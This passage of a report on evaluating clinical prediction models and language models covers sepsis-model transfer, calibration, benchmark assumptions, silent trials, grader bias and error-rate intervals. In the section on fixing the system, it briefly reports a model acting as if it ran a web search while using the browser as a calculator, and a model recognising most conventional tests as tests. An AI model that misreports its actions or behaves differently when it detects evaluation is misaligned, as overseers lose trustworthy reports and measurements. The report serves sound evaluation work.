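Wong and colleagues ran version 2 alongside the original, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. It also depended much less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 when they counted only scores from before the first relevant order. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop under the Sepsis-3 definition, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, a blood test often used when sepsis is a concern.

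Even after the model was tuned to each hospital's patients, the same score still meant different things at different hospitals, so each had to find its own threshold. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic suggested 25 for a first evaluation, which would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three hospitals.

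The model is best at telling patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, where its AUROC is highest, but its alerts are right more often at Oregon because sepsis is more common there. In 1,000 visits to MetroHealth, about 18 patients have sepsis. The model catches 11 of them and wrongly flags about 39 other patients, so about one alert in five is right. In 1,000 visits to Oregon, 64 patients have sepsis. The model catches 38 of them and wrongly flags 112 others, so about one alert in four is right.

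The table also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available yet. They excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then, who made up 30% of septic patients at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting these patients as missed would lower the share of cases the model caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. In the benefits office's terms, this is a coverage problem, and it depends partly on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works.

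If staff act on a model's alerts during a test, an alert could also increase its own chance of being counted as correct. It may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those orders to identify a suspected infection. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the change of model, which suggests that the effect was small. The silent test by Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem, and its AUROC of 0.89 falls within the range for the four systems.

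It is unclear how much the tuning helped, because Wong and colleagues had no untuned version to compare. Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned version at three other hospitals in the Boston area and found an AUROC of 0.86, also within that range. But they calculated this from one score per patient, either the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%.

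### Why performance changes from place to place

Van Calster and colleagues attribute such variation in model performance to differences in patients and measurements and to change over time, and they give examples of each. One is EuroSCORE, which came to overestimate deaths as patients and surgical care changed.

Differences between patients can change the c-statistic even if a model works the same way for each kind of patient. Ranking a healthy 30-year-old below a frail 80-year-old is easier than ranking two frail 80-year-olds, so a more uniform group tends to produce a lower c-statistic. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median c-statistic was 0.76 on the data used to build them and 0.64 on new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the median on new data to 0.68, so more uniform patients accounted for about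 a third of the fall. The new data came from clinical trials, which often select similar patients.

The results from Dutta and colleagues show a larger gap of this kind. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits, but in about two-thirds of them the patient went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, which is the more relevant figure for a ward doctor.

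The same thing could happen to the benefits office. Suppose a confidence score does nothing except give standard forms a higher value than free-text letters. The score would have a c-statistic of 0.66 with the office's usual mix of letters and error rates, but 0.5 at an office that received only free-text letters.

It is hard to guess whether a model will do better or worse in a new population. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the first sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. But Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours in which prediction models did better at specialist cancer centres, where 26% of the tumours were malignant, than at other centres, where 10% were.

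Measurements can also mislead in less obvious ways. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained to detect hip fractures from X-rays. As Van Calster and colleagues recount, its c-statistic was 0.78 on images held back from training. It fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture images only with non-fracture images from patients of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and history of falls. It fell to 0.52 when they also matched the images on features of the hospital process, including scanner model, manufacturer and order priority.

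The model had apparently learned very little about fractures beyond what those features could predict. An urgent order, for instance, probably meant that a doctor already suspected a break. These clues worked on the held-back images because those images came from the same hospitals as the training images. Another hospital might use one scanner for everybody or mark every order as urgent, which would remove the clue.

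Human judgement varies too. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. A model trained on one expert's labels could lose accuracy simply because it was tested against another's. According to Van Calster and colleagues, more careful measurement at the new hospital can also make predictions worse, because the model was trained on less careful measurements.

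### Why calibration usually breaks first

Suppose patients with some disease die half as often at a second hospital because its nursing is better, and the model has no data on nursing. Its predicted risks will be about twice as high as they should be, but the patients it ranks highest may still be those in most danger. Van Calster and colleagues report that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination when a model is moved to a new location.

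They give the example of a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries:

| Measure | Pooled result | 95% prediction interval for a new site | Value for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 1 |
| Observed deaths divided by predicted deaths | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 | 1 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 1 |

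A new hospital could expect the model to rank its patients by risk better than chance. But for every 100 deaths the model predicted, as few as 23 or as many as 189 might occur, so the hospital could not know in advance whether to adjust the predicted risks up or down.

The *calibration slope* measures whether predictions are too extreme. A slope of 0.5 means that real differences in risk between patients, measured in log-odds, are half as large as predicted. If the model predicted risks of 50% and 88% for two patients, and the first was right, the second patient's real risk would be about 73%. The whole interval for the slope lies below 1, so a new hospital could at least expect the predictions to be too extreme.

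Poor calibration can matter more than a slightly lower c-statistic to a user who relies on a threshold. Suppose another council accepts the model's answers when their confidence score is at least 0.90, and finds that 3% of them are wrong. The benefits office uses the same threshold, but its scans are fainter, and 8% of the answers it accepts are wrong. The score may rank letters equally well in both places, but errors cost the benefits office an average of 4.80 per accepted letter, while checking each one would cost 3.

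Most of these failures have a counterpart when an office uses a language model:

| Cause | How it showed in medicine | What to look for with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The test measures a stand-in for the real outcome | Epic's first model learned to predict sepsis as hospitals billed it | An answer key that records where clerks first sent each letter, including their mistakes |
| The inputs reveal what someone already suspects | The sepsis model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 without the scores that followed doctors' orders | Old test letters that carry a team's stamp or a clerk's note |
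| The model relies on clues from the local process | The hip-fracture model's c-statistic fell from 0.78 to 0.52 after matching | Success that depends on one office's templates, scanner or file names |
| The new cases are more alike | More uniform patients explained about a third of the fall for 104 cardiovascular models | A score that separates forms from free-text letters but cannot rank the free-text letters |
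| The event is more or less common | MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than Oregon but less trustworthy alerts | A trial with a different share of appeals, which changes how often the label "appeal" is right |
| The same score means different things | Catching 60% of sepsis cases took a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another | A confidence threshold copied from the supplier or another office |
| The test leaves out awkward cases | The version 2 study excluded 10% to 30% of septic patients | Published accuracy that omits illegible scans, very long letters or refusals to answer |
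| The test counts the wrong unit | Version 2's AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction | Success counted once per claimant when the office acts on every letter |
| Cases and measurements change | EuroSCORE came to overestimate deaths | A new claim form, or an update to the model |

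## Judging whether a published language-model result applies to one's own use

Suppose the supplier tells the benefits office that its model sorted 96% of letters correctly in a published test. Hospitals that bought the first Epic Sepsis Model also had a published figure, but it didn't guarantee the same performance on their own patients. To judge whether the 96% applies to its own letters, the office needs to list the test's conditions, mark which hold in its own use, and decide which differences need testing.

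Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, propose a form for making this judgment, called a *BenchmarkCard*. A benchmark's designers fill in their half once, with facts such as who wrote the examples and what the score counts. Each prospective user then notes whether those conditions hold in their own setting. Raman and colleagues have not tested whether the cards lead to better decisions, but a user can ask the same questions without a completed card.

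The card sorts the conditions into two kinds. A *task assumption* is that exchanges with the model in the test resemble those in actual use. Anyone with a sample of prompts and responses from both can check it. An *outcome assumption* is that a good score leads to the result the user wants. Checking it requires evidence beyond the exchanges, such as what people did with the model's answer and what happened to them afterwards.

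With questions adapted from Raman and colleagues, the office's card might look like this:

| Question | Kind of assumption | Supplier's test | Does it hold at the office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | – | Sorting letters to public bodies | Yes |
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | Members of the public, 80% of them on standard forms | Partly: forms make up only 40% of the office's letters |
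| Does each example contain all the information needed? | Task | Yes, because the testers left out illegible scans | No |
| Does the model get one message or a conversation? | Task | One letter at a time | Yes |
| Does the test treat the model's answer as the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | Yes, for letters that the office delegates |
| What does the score count? | Outcome | Letters sent to the right team | Partly: a missed appeal deadline does more harm than a late change of address |

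Some differences are harmless. The office's letters will have different postcodes from the test letters, but this is unlikely to make the model send an appeal to the records team. The mix of letters matters more. If the error rate is 2% on forms and 12% on free-text letters, accuracy is 96% on the supplier's mix and 92% on the office's. If only the mix differed, the office could correct for this by reweighting the supplier's results.

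Delegation also spares the office from having to study how clerks respond to the model, because nobody reviews the model's answer before the letter goes to a team. That response does matter when someone asks a chatbot about a headache, because the person still has to decide what to do.

### From 95% to 34%

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people decide what to do in a medical situation. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally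 use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

When the models received the doctors' full text, they named at least one relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time. Raman and colleagues analysed the trial again to find out where the difference arose:

| What the model received, and whose answer counted | Relevant condition identified | Change |
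|---|---|---|
| A complete description by doctors; the model's answer | 95% | – |
| A single message by a patient; the model's answer | 83% | −12 points |
| A conversation with a patient; the model's answer | 64% | −19 points |
| A conversation with a patient; the patient's answer | 34% | −30 points |

They treat the gap as a sum, with one term for each assumption that fails:

performance in use − performance on the benchmark = −12 − 19 − 30 = −61 points

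The first 31 points of the gap come from task assumptions, and a benchmark built from patients' own messages and conversations could have revealed them. Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 to outcome assumptions, because only an experiment with people shows which answer participants finally choose. They conclude that changing the benchmark could close only about half of the gap.

The conversations help explain the losses. Bean and colleagues read 30 closely and found that 16 users left out important information in their first message. Only seven of those 16 mentioned further symptoms later. This problem doesn't appear when the prompt is complete, because somebody has already interviewed the patient. Doctors can often make the diagnosis largely from that interview. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 outpatients in which doctors'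 diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

However, the even split between task and outcome depends on the order of the steps. In the last step, users kept 34 of every 64 correct answers, or about 53%. If they would keep the same share when the model had complete information, applying that step first would lower performance from 95% to about 50%, and the task assumptions would account for only the remaining 16 points. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the order affects the results and offer the sum as a rough way to rank assumptions, not as a precise measurement. They also warn that numbers from one trial may not generalise. The count of correct conversations is also uncertain. Bean and colleagues found a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, which would place about 26 points of the drop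 before the user's decision and 34 after it.

A stricter benchmark that scored only the condition the model recommended most strongly would probably also have revealed part of the last 30 points of loss, without any human participants. On average, the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those suggestions were right. A conversation counted as a success if any suggestion was right, but users then had to pick from the list, and they named only 1.3 conditions on average.

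A benchmark score would not have provided the control group's results. Its members had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had, so people did worse at this with a chatbot than with the sources they already had. In choosing a course of action, the models alone were right 56% of the time and their users about 43%, with no significant difference between the chatbot and control groups. For a health service that mainly wants people to go to the right place, the gap between the models alone and their users is therefore about 13 points, instead of the 61 points for naming conditions.

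Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three. A current model may ask better questions and give clearer advice, so the sizes of the losses are out of date. But Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models, which are also no longer current, and found no overall improvement with newer versions. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time.

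### Information the model has to ask for

Patients in a conversation may volunteer too little. A model that works through a hospital case has to ask for each examination and test result itself. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, measured what this costs, using records of 2,400 real patients with one of four abdominal conditions. They first gave each model all the relevant information. Then they gave it only the history of the patient's illness and let it request the rest:

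| Model | Everything provided | Model requests information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Part of the loss came from models stopping too early. WizardLM asked for a physical examination in only 64% of cases, although the guidelines for all four conditions recommend one. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised one model's accuracy on one condition by 7 points and lowered another's by almost 11.

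All of these models were versions of Llama 2, partly because the data's terms of use prohibited sending records to outside companies. Members of the same group have since built a larger test, *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), in which the model must request information in 10,000 cases covering 19 conditions. The larger models reached 82% to 88%, while a small model, Qwen3.5 2B, reached only 51%. Because the cases are different, the rise from about 50% in 2024 isn't an exact measure of progress, but the 2024 results are clearly a poor guide to what a large model can do now.

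The new test also has conditions to record. Schwethelm and colleagues selected patients whose records contained enough evidence for a diagnosis, for example by requiring a heart tracing where a heart attack was possible. They also took findings from discharge summaries, which doctors write afterwards and may strip of distracting observations. A hospital would have neither advantage with its incoming patients.

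### Approval from people who did not see the patient

Hager and colleagues knew the right diagnosis for every patient. Many evaluations instead rely on someone's opinion of the model's work. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared several such opinions at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient and drafted a care plan, and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician examined the same patient independently, treated them, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which.

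The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the model's feedback and said in 95% of cases that the model helped them provide better care. Academic doctors who reviewed the notes of 59 selected patients also preferred the revised plans, and the share in which they found an error fell by 16 percentage points. For the physicians who had examined those 59 patients, the share fell by only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Across the wider group of patients, the examining physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and almost as many of the revised ones.

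The physicians on site may have been wrong. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, and Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors may have known more about the long-term benefits of treating it. But laboratory tests offered little support for the favourable reviews. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three.

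Even a physician's rating is only a stand-in for the patient's health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians in Kenya to work with or without a language model and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Reviewers more often approved of the treatment plans written with the model's help, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. The better-rated plans may therefore have helped a little. The researchers report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

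Checking an outcome assumption is much easier for the benefits office. It can record which team finally dealt with each letter and whether any appeal arrived late, and it will have hundreds of cases within weeks.

### A smaller model in another language

A published result may also come from a different model from the one the user will run. Clinics with little money or unreliable internet may need a small model that runs on a local computer. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Five were small enough to run locally, and the sixth was a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for partially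 correct, 0 for wrong or unintelligible and −1 for harmful.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Five small models, on average | 1.57 | −0.03 |

Small models scored slightly below zero in Hausa. In English, they scored 0.43 points lower than the frontier model, and the frontier model scored 0.25 points lower in Hausa than in English. Adding those two differences predicts a score of 1.32 for small models in Hausa, much higher than the actual result. Some small models gave no usable answer, while others gave fluent advice that was wrong. The two models with extra medical training did no better in Hausa than the general ones.

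The study is small, with 128 responses and a single frontier model, some of whose answers are missing because of service errors. The raters had no clinical qualifications and often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful, mainly because one of them counted unintelligible replies to emergencies as harm. Depending on how the researchers settled these disagreements, 25% or 38% of the small models' Hausa answers counted as harmful. The evidence for a gap between the small models and the frontier model is stronger. The second rater's average score for Hausa answers was 0.18 for the small models and 2.00 for the frontier model.

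The benefits office could make the same mistake if the supplier tested its largest model on letters in English but sold the office a cheaper one. Testing the cheaper model in English and the larger one in other languages would not show how the cheaper one handles those languages. The office's card therefore needs a row for the exact model and a row for the language, and the office needs to test that model on letters in that language.

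### What benchmark rankings are good for

Supporters of benchmarks can fairly reply that a score can be useful without carrying over exactly. Benchmarks have guided much of the progress in machine learning by showing which of two models is better, and their designers can make them more realistic. Raman and colleagues agree that this works well in fields such as programming, where a test can reproduce the conditions of use, but object that a test can't reproduce patients' behaviour in the same way.

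There is good evidence that model rankings carry over from one benchmark to another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analyses public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two underlying dimensions account for most of the variation in scores, and a few known scores can predict most of the meaningful rankings on other benchmarks. The predictions are unreliable for a model whose pattern of strengths is unlike any other model's.

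Broad rankings can also hold on realistic questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that the three general models did better than two specialised medical tools on licensing exam questions, simulated medical conversations and real questions from physicians. Gemini led on the exam with 97.4%, but GPT led on the conversations with 88.0%, about 9 points ahead of Gemini. A buyer could therefore use the exam to choose between the two groups, but not to pick the best model for conversations.

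Model rankings can change with the interface, even when the questions stay the same. Testers usually reach a model through an *API*, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, while most people type into a chat window. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions both ways to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The API scores were 3.4 points higher on average. Across nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

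The correlation was highest where the systems differed most. It was 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge with scores from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where all the scores fell between about 92% and 96%. A buyer can therefore take a lead of 30 points seriously and mostly ignore a lead of 2. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the companies ran the same model behind both routes, so some of the differences may come from the models themselves. Either way, the product the buyer uses performs differently from the published test.

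None of these studies compares rankings with the results of people's work, but Bean and colleagues' trial allows a small comparison. Of the three models, Command R+ was the worst at naming relevant conditions alone, yet it mentioned one in the largest share of conversations. Its users then named the fewest relevant conditions. This pattern could be due to chance, since there were only three models and the differences were small. Bean and colleagues also made a comparison with more data, scoring each model on licensing exam questions about the conditions in each scenario. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model. In some cases, the model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

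The researchers also tried a more realistic benchmark, in which GPT-4o played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much closer to the real users' 34% than the original 95% was. But they chose the right course of action 57% of the time, which was no closer to the real users' score than the models' score alone had been. Their scores for naming conditions also had no relationship to real users' scores on the same scenarios, so the benchmark didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult or help anyone decide which cases to delegate.

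You also can't tell from a ranking whether the best model is good enough. If one model sorts 96% of letters correctly and another 90%, the office has a reason to try the first one. But before delegating a given kind of letter, it needs to know whether the model's error rate on that kind is below 5%.

### Choosing which differences to test

Raman and colleagues recommend checking assumptions in stages. After completing the card, a user collects a sample of real exchanges and measures how much performance drops when each task assumption fails. If the drops are small, or the user can reduce them, the user then ranks the outcome assumptions by importance and looks for existing evidence on them. Only the important ones that still lack evidence need a new experiment with people.

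The acceptance rule can shorten the list further, because a difference matters only if it could change the decision. The office would delegate forms at an error rate of 2%, so a difference would have to add more than 3 points to change that. The average gap that Wang and colleagues found between the API and chat windows, 3.4 points, would exceed this, although it comes from very different tasks. If staff will paste letters into a chat window, the office should test the model that way. Copying a chat product's settings into the API may not make the results match. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions, the average size of the difference in accuracy barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

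The error rate on free-text letters is already 12%. A difference that makes the model worse on them wouldn't change the decision, so the office doesn't need to measure it before delegating the forms. The office would need to investigate only a difference that might bring the rate below 5%, such as a newer model.

The office should also check that the published score measures the property it plans to rely on. AUROC, for example, does not measure calibration. In *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built medical prediction models. Two of the models for a diabetes dataset had almost the same AUROC, 0.670 and 0.671, but their average calibration errors were 0.006 and 0.154.

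Existing benchmarks may already contain some relevant cases. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that searches them for items matching a use described in words. Its automatic relevance ratings were close to people's on average for most kinds of search, but agreed only weakly to moderately with people's on which results were more relevant. The office would still have to read the results, and public test items are unlikely to include its own faint scans.

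Raman and colleagues argue that checking need not be burdensome, because testing task assumptions takes only a few samples from the intended setting. That is true for large failures. A hundred letters would almost certainly reveal a fall in accuracy from 95% to 83%. But if the model's accuracy on the office's letters were 92%, there would still be about a 9% chance that it sorted at least 96 of the hundred correctly, and the office would wrongly conclude that the supplier's figure applied to its letters.

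## Testing the model on a sample of one's own cases

Since a hundred letters are too few to reveal a modest drop in accuracy, the benefits office decides to test the model on 400 of its own. The test has six steps. Each has a usual mistake, which often leaves a visible sign:

| Step | Usual mistake | Sign of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Draw letters at random from everything that arrives | Taking whatever is easy to export | The sample has a different share of forms or scans from the post-room log |
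| Fix the model version, prompt and tools | Improving the prompt on the test letters | Accuracy falls on letters that nobody looked at while writing the prompt |
| Run the model silently beside the clerks | Letting clerks see its answers | The clerks' own sorting moves towards the model's once the trial starts |
| Have people who cannot see the output set the right answers | Asking people to confirm or correct the model's answer | Graders who see the answer agree with the model more than graders who do not |
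| Measure disagreement between graders | Treating one clerk's answers as perfect | A second clerk disagrees with the first about as often as the model does |
| Analyse each kind of letter separately | Looking for promising groups after seeing the results | A group's low error rate disappears on new letters |

### Drawing letters from real traffic

The office receives 4,000 letters a month, so it can set aside one in ten at random as they arrive. The sample should keep blank pages, letters meant for other departments and everything else the model would have to handle.

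A random sample of letters is likely to represent the full set better than a selection of the most varied ones. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of drawing test cases from about 100,000 monthly requests to the language models at T-Tech, a Russian technology company. Random sampling reproduced the mix of internal applications almost exactly, while picking the most dissimilar requests badly distorted it. The random sample contained many near-duplicates, because templates generate much of the traffic. An estimate of the error rate should include these near-duplicates, since they will be just as common in use. They are a drawback only when the aim is to discover new kinds of mistake.

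Testing on difficult cases alone is also misleading. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested OpenAI models on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the results with those from prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. When the frequency of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests on ordinary conversations had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, and the tests on difficult prompts 54%. Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model did as well on average as testing on ordinary conversations.

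The same researchers found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's time in use than between successive models. The office should therefore spread its sample over the whole month, and over a busy season if it has one.

New letters also cannot have been in the model's training data. If the supplier trained the model on the office's archive, or the office took the examples in its prompt from there, the model may do well on old letters because it was already given the answers. A clear fall in accuracy on letters that arrived after the training data ends is a sign of this, although the letters themselves may also have changed.

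### Fixing the system and running it silently

The office should record the exact model version, prompt, settings and tools, and keep them fixed during the test. It should also use the same scanner and text-recognition software it will use in practice. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test set-up and the real product, and much less to differences in what users asked.

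A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of ordinary conversations. The model is less likely to recognise a test if the letters reach it through the normal route, with no special heading.

In the next step, which hospitals call a *silent trial* or *shadow mode*, the model runs on live cases but nobody sees or acts on its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to the heart services over six months, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest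 X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes the same precaution with software that reads chest X-rays, taken partly to rule out *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with a machine's answer.

A silent trial can measure accuracy, speed and technical faults on incoming cases, but *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it cannot directly show whether the system would save staff time or change their decisions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI, reports that terms for these trials vary and that there is no formal guidance on how to run them. A buyer should therefore ask what a supplier means by "silent trial".

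The office also cannot rely on its existing process for the right answers. *The silent trial* tested a model that looks for blocked kidneys, and counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery. But whether a patient has surgery depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes. Where a letter was sent similarly depends partly on the clerk's judgement, so the office needs people to grade the 400 letters separately.

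### Setting the right answers

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how results change when graders see the model's answer and are asked to correct it. Its 410 participants, recruited online, assigned themes such as mistrust of vaccines to quotations from community discussions. Five people labelled each quotation. Some participants worked unaided, and others first saw labels suggested by a language model.

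The researchers then used the majority's labels as the answer key. They scored the model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if the model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided graders and 0.79 against graders who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions didn't save any time.

Agreement between graders rose too, which would normally suggest careful grading. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose went from 8% when they worked unaided to 38% when the labels were already highlighted on their screens. The themes were open to interpretation and the graders were not experts, so experienced clerks sorting letters would probably be less suggestible. But the same doubt applies to the answer key at T-Tech, where a language model wrote the reference answers and people checked them. The checkers accepted 97.7% of the answers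 to classification tasks unchanged, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many were right.

In the office, then, two clerks who have not seen the model's answers should each decide where every letter belongs. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the clerks agree on 95% of letters and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. That is high, but the clerks still disagree on 20 letters. If exactly one clerk is wrong in each case, their average error rate is 2.5%. Using one clerk's answers as the key would then make a model with a 2% error rate on forms appear to have one of about 4.4%, because most of the clerk's mistakes would count against the model.

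Whoever has the authority to settle disputes should decide the correct answers for these 20 letters before anyone sees the model's answers. Rechecking only the letters the model seems to have got wrong can only lower its error count, because nobody would recheck letters where the clerk and the model made the same mistake.

### What 32 errors in 400 letters show

The model sorts 32 of the 400 letters wrongly:

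| | Letters | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms | 160 | 3 | 1.9% | 0.6% to 5.4% |
| Free-text letters | 240 | 29 | 12.1% | 8.5% to 16.8% |
| All letters | 400 | 32 | 8.0% | 5.7% to 11.1% |

If the office repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. These are *Wilson intervals*. For an observed rate *p* among *n* letters, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

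[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 5.3% to 10.7% for all letters, which is similar. But it fails when errors are few. If the model had sorted all 160 forms correctly, the formula would give 0% to 0%, as if the office were certain of the error rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative, and standard statistical software calculates both.

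These formulas assume that the letters are independent. If one claimant sent five letters in the same handwriting, the model may get all of them right or all of them wrong, so the five provide little more evidence than one. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped questions is also unreliable in small samples, so the simplest remedy is to choose a sample in which few people appear more than once. Likewise, running the model five times on each of 160 forms does not provide as much evidence as running it once on 800 different forms.

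The free-text letters are clearly unsuitable for delegation, since their whole interval lies above the office's 5% threshold. For the forms, the office mainly needs to know how high the error rate could be. A *one-sided upper bound* answers this. It is the rate *u* at which three or fewer errors in 160 forms would occur only 5% of the time:

P(3 or fewer errors in 160, if the true rate is *u*) = 0.05

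The solution is *u* = 4.8%, just under the threshold. The office should choose this one-sided test before it sees the results, because the upper end of the two-sided interval, 5.4%, would lead to the opposite decision. A fourth error would have raised the one-sided bound to 5.6%.

Requiring the bound to be below 5% is stricter than the acceptance rule, which only compares average costs. A manager who cared only about average costs could act on the best estimate, 1.9%. The stricter test offers some protection against bad luck, but it often rejects a good model. If the true error rate on forms is 2%, the model has only about a 60% chance of passing a test of 160 forms, which allows at most three errors. With 400 forms, where up to 12 errors would pass, the chance rises to about 94%.

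The 5% limit on the chance of passing by luck also holds only for a single planned test. Suppose the true error rate on forms is exactly 5%, so they should fail. A manager checks 59 forms and passes them if there are no errors, but otherwise continues to 160 and accepts up to three errors in total. Either check alone would pass the forms by luck less than 5% of the time, but together they do so 7.5% of the time. Dividing the letters into many groups also raises the chance that something passes by luck. Among 20 groups that should all fail, one might well pass, so the office should name the groups that matter in advance and test any surprising ones again on new letters.

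### Why evidence for very low error rates is expensive

Suppose the model makes no errors at all in *n* letters. The upper bound is then the rate *u* for which (1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *u*) = −3.0, and ln(1 − *u*) is close to −*u* when *u* is small, so:

*u* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table applies it to the office, where grading a letter once costs 3:

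| Letters graded with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Cost of grading |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 180 |
| 300 | 1% | 900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 |
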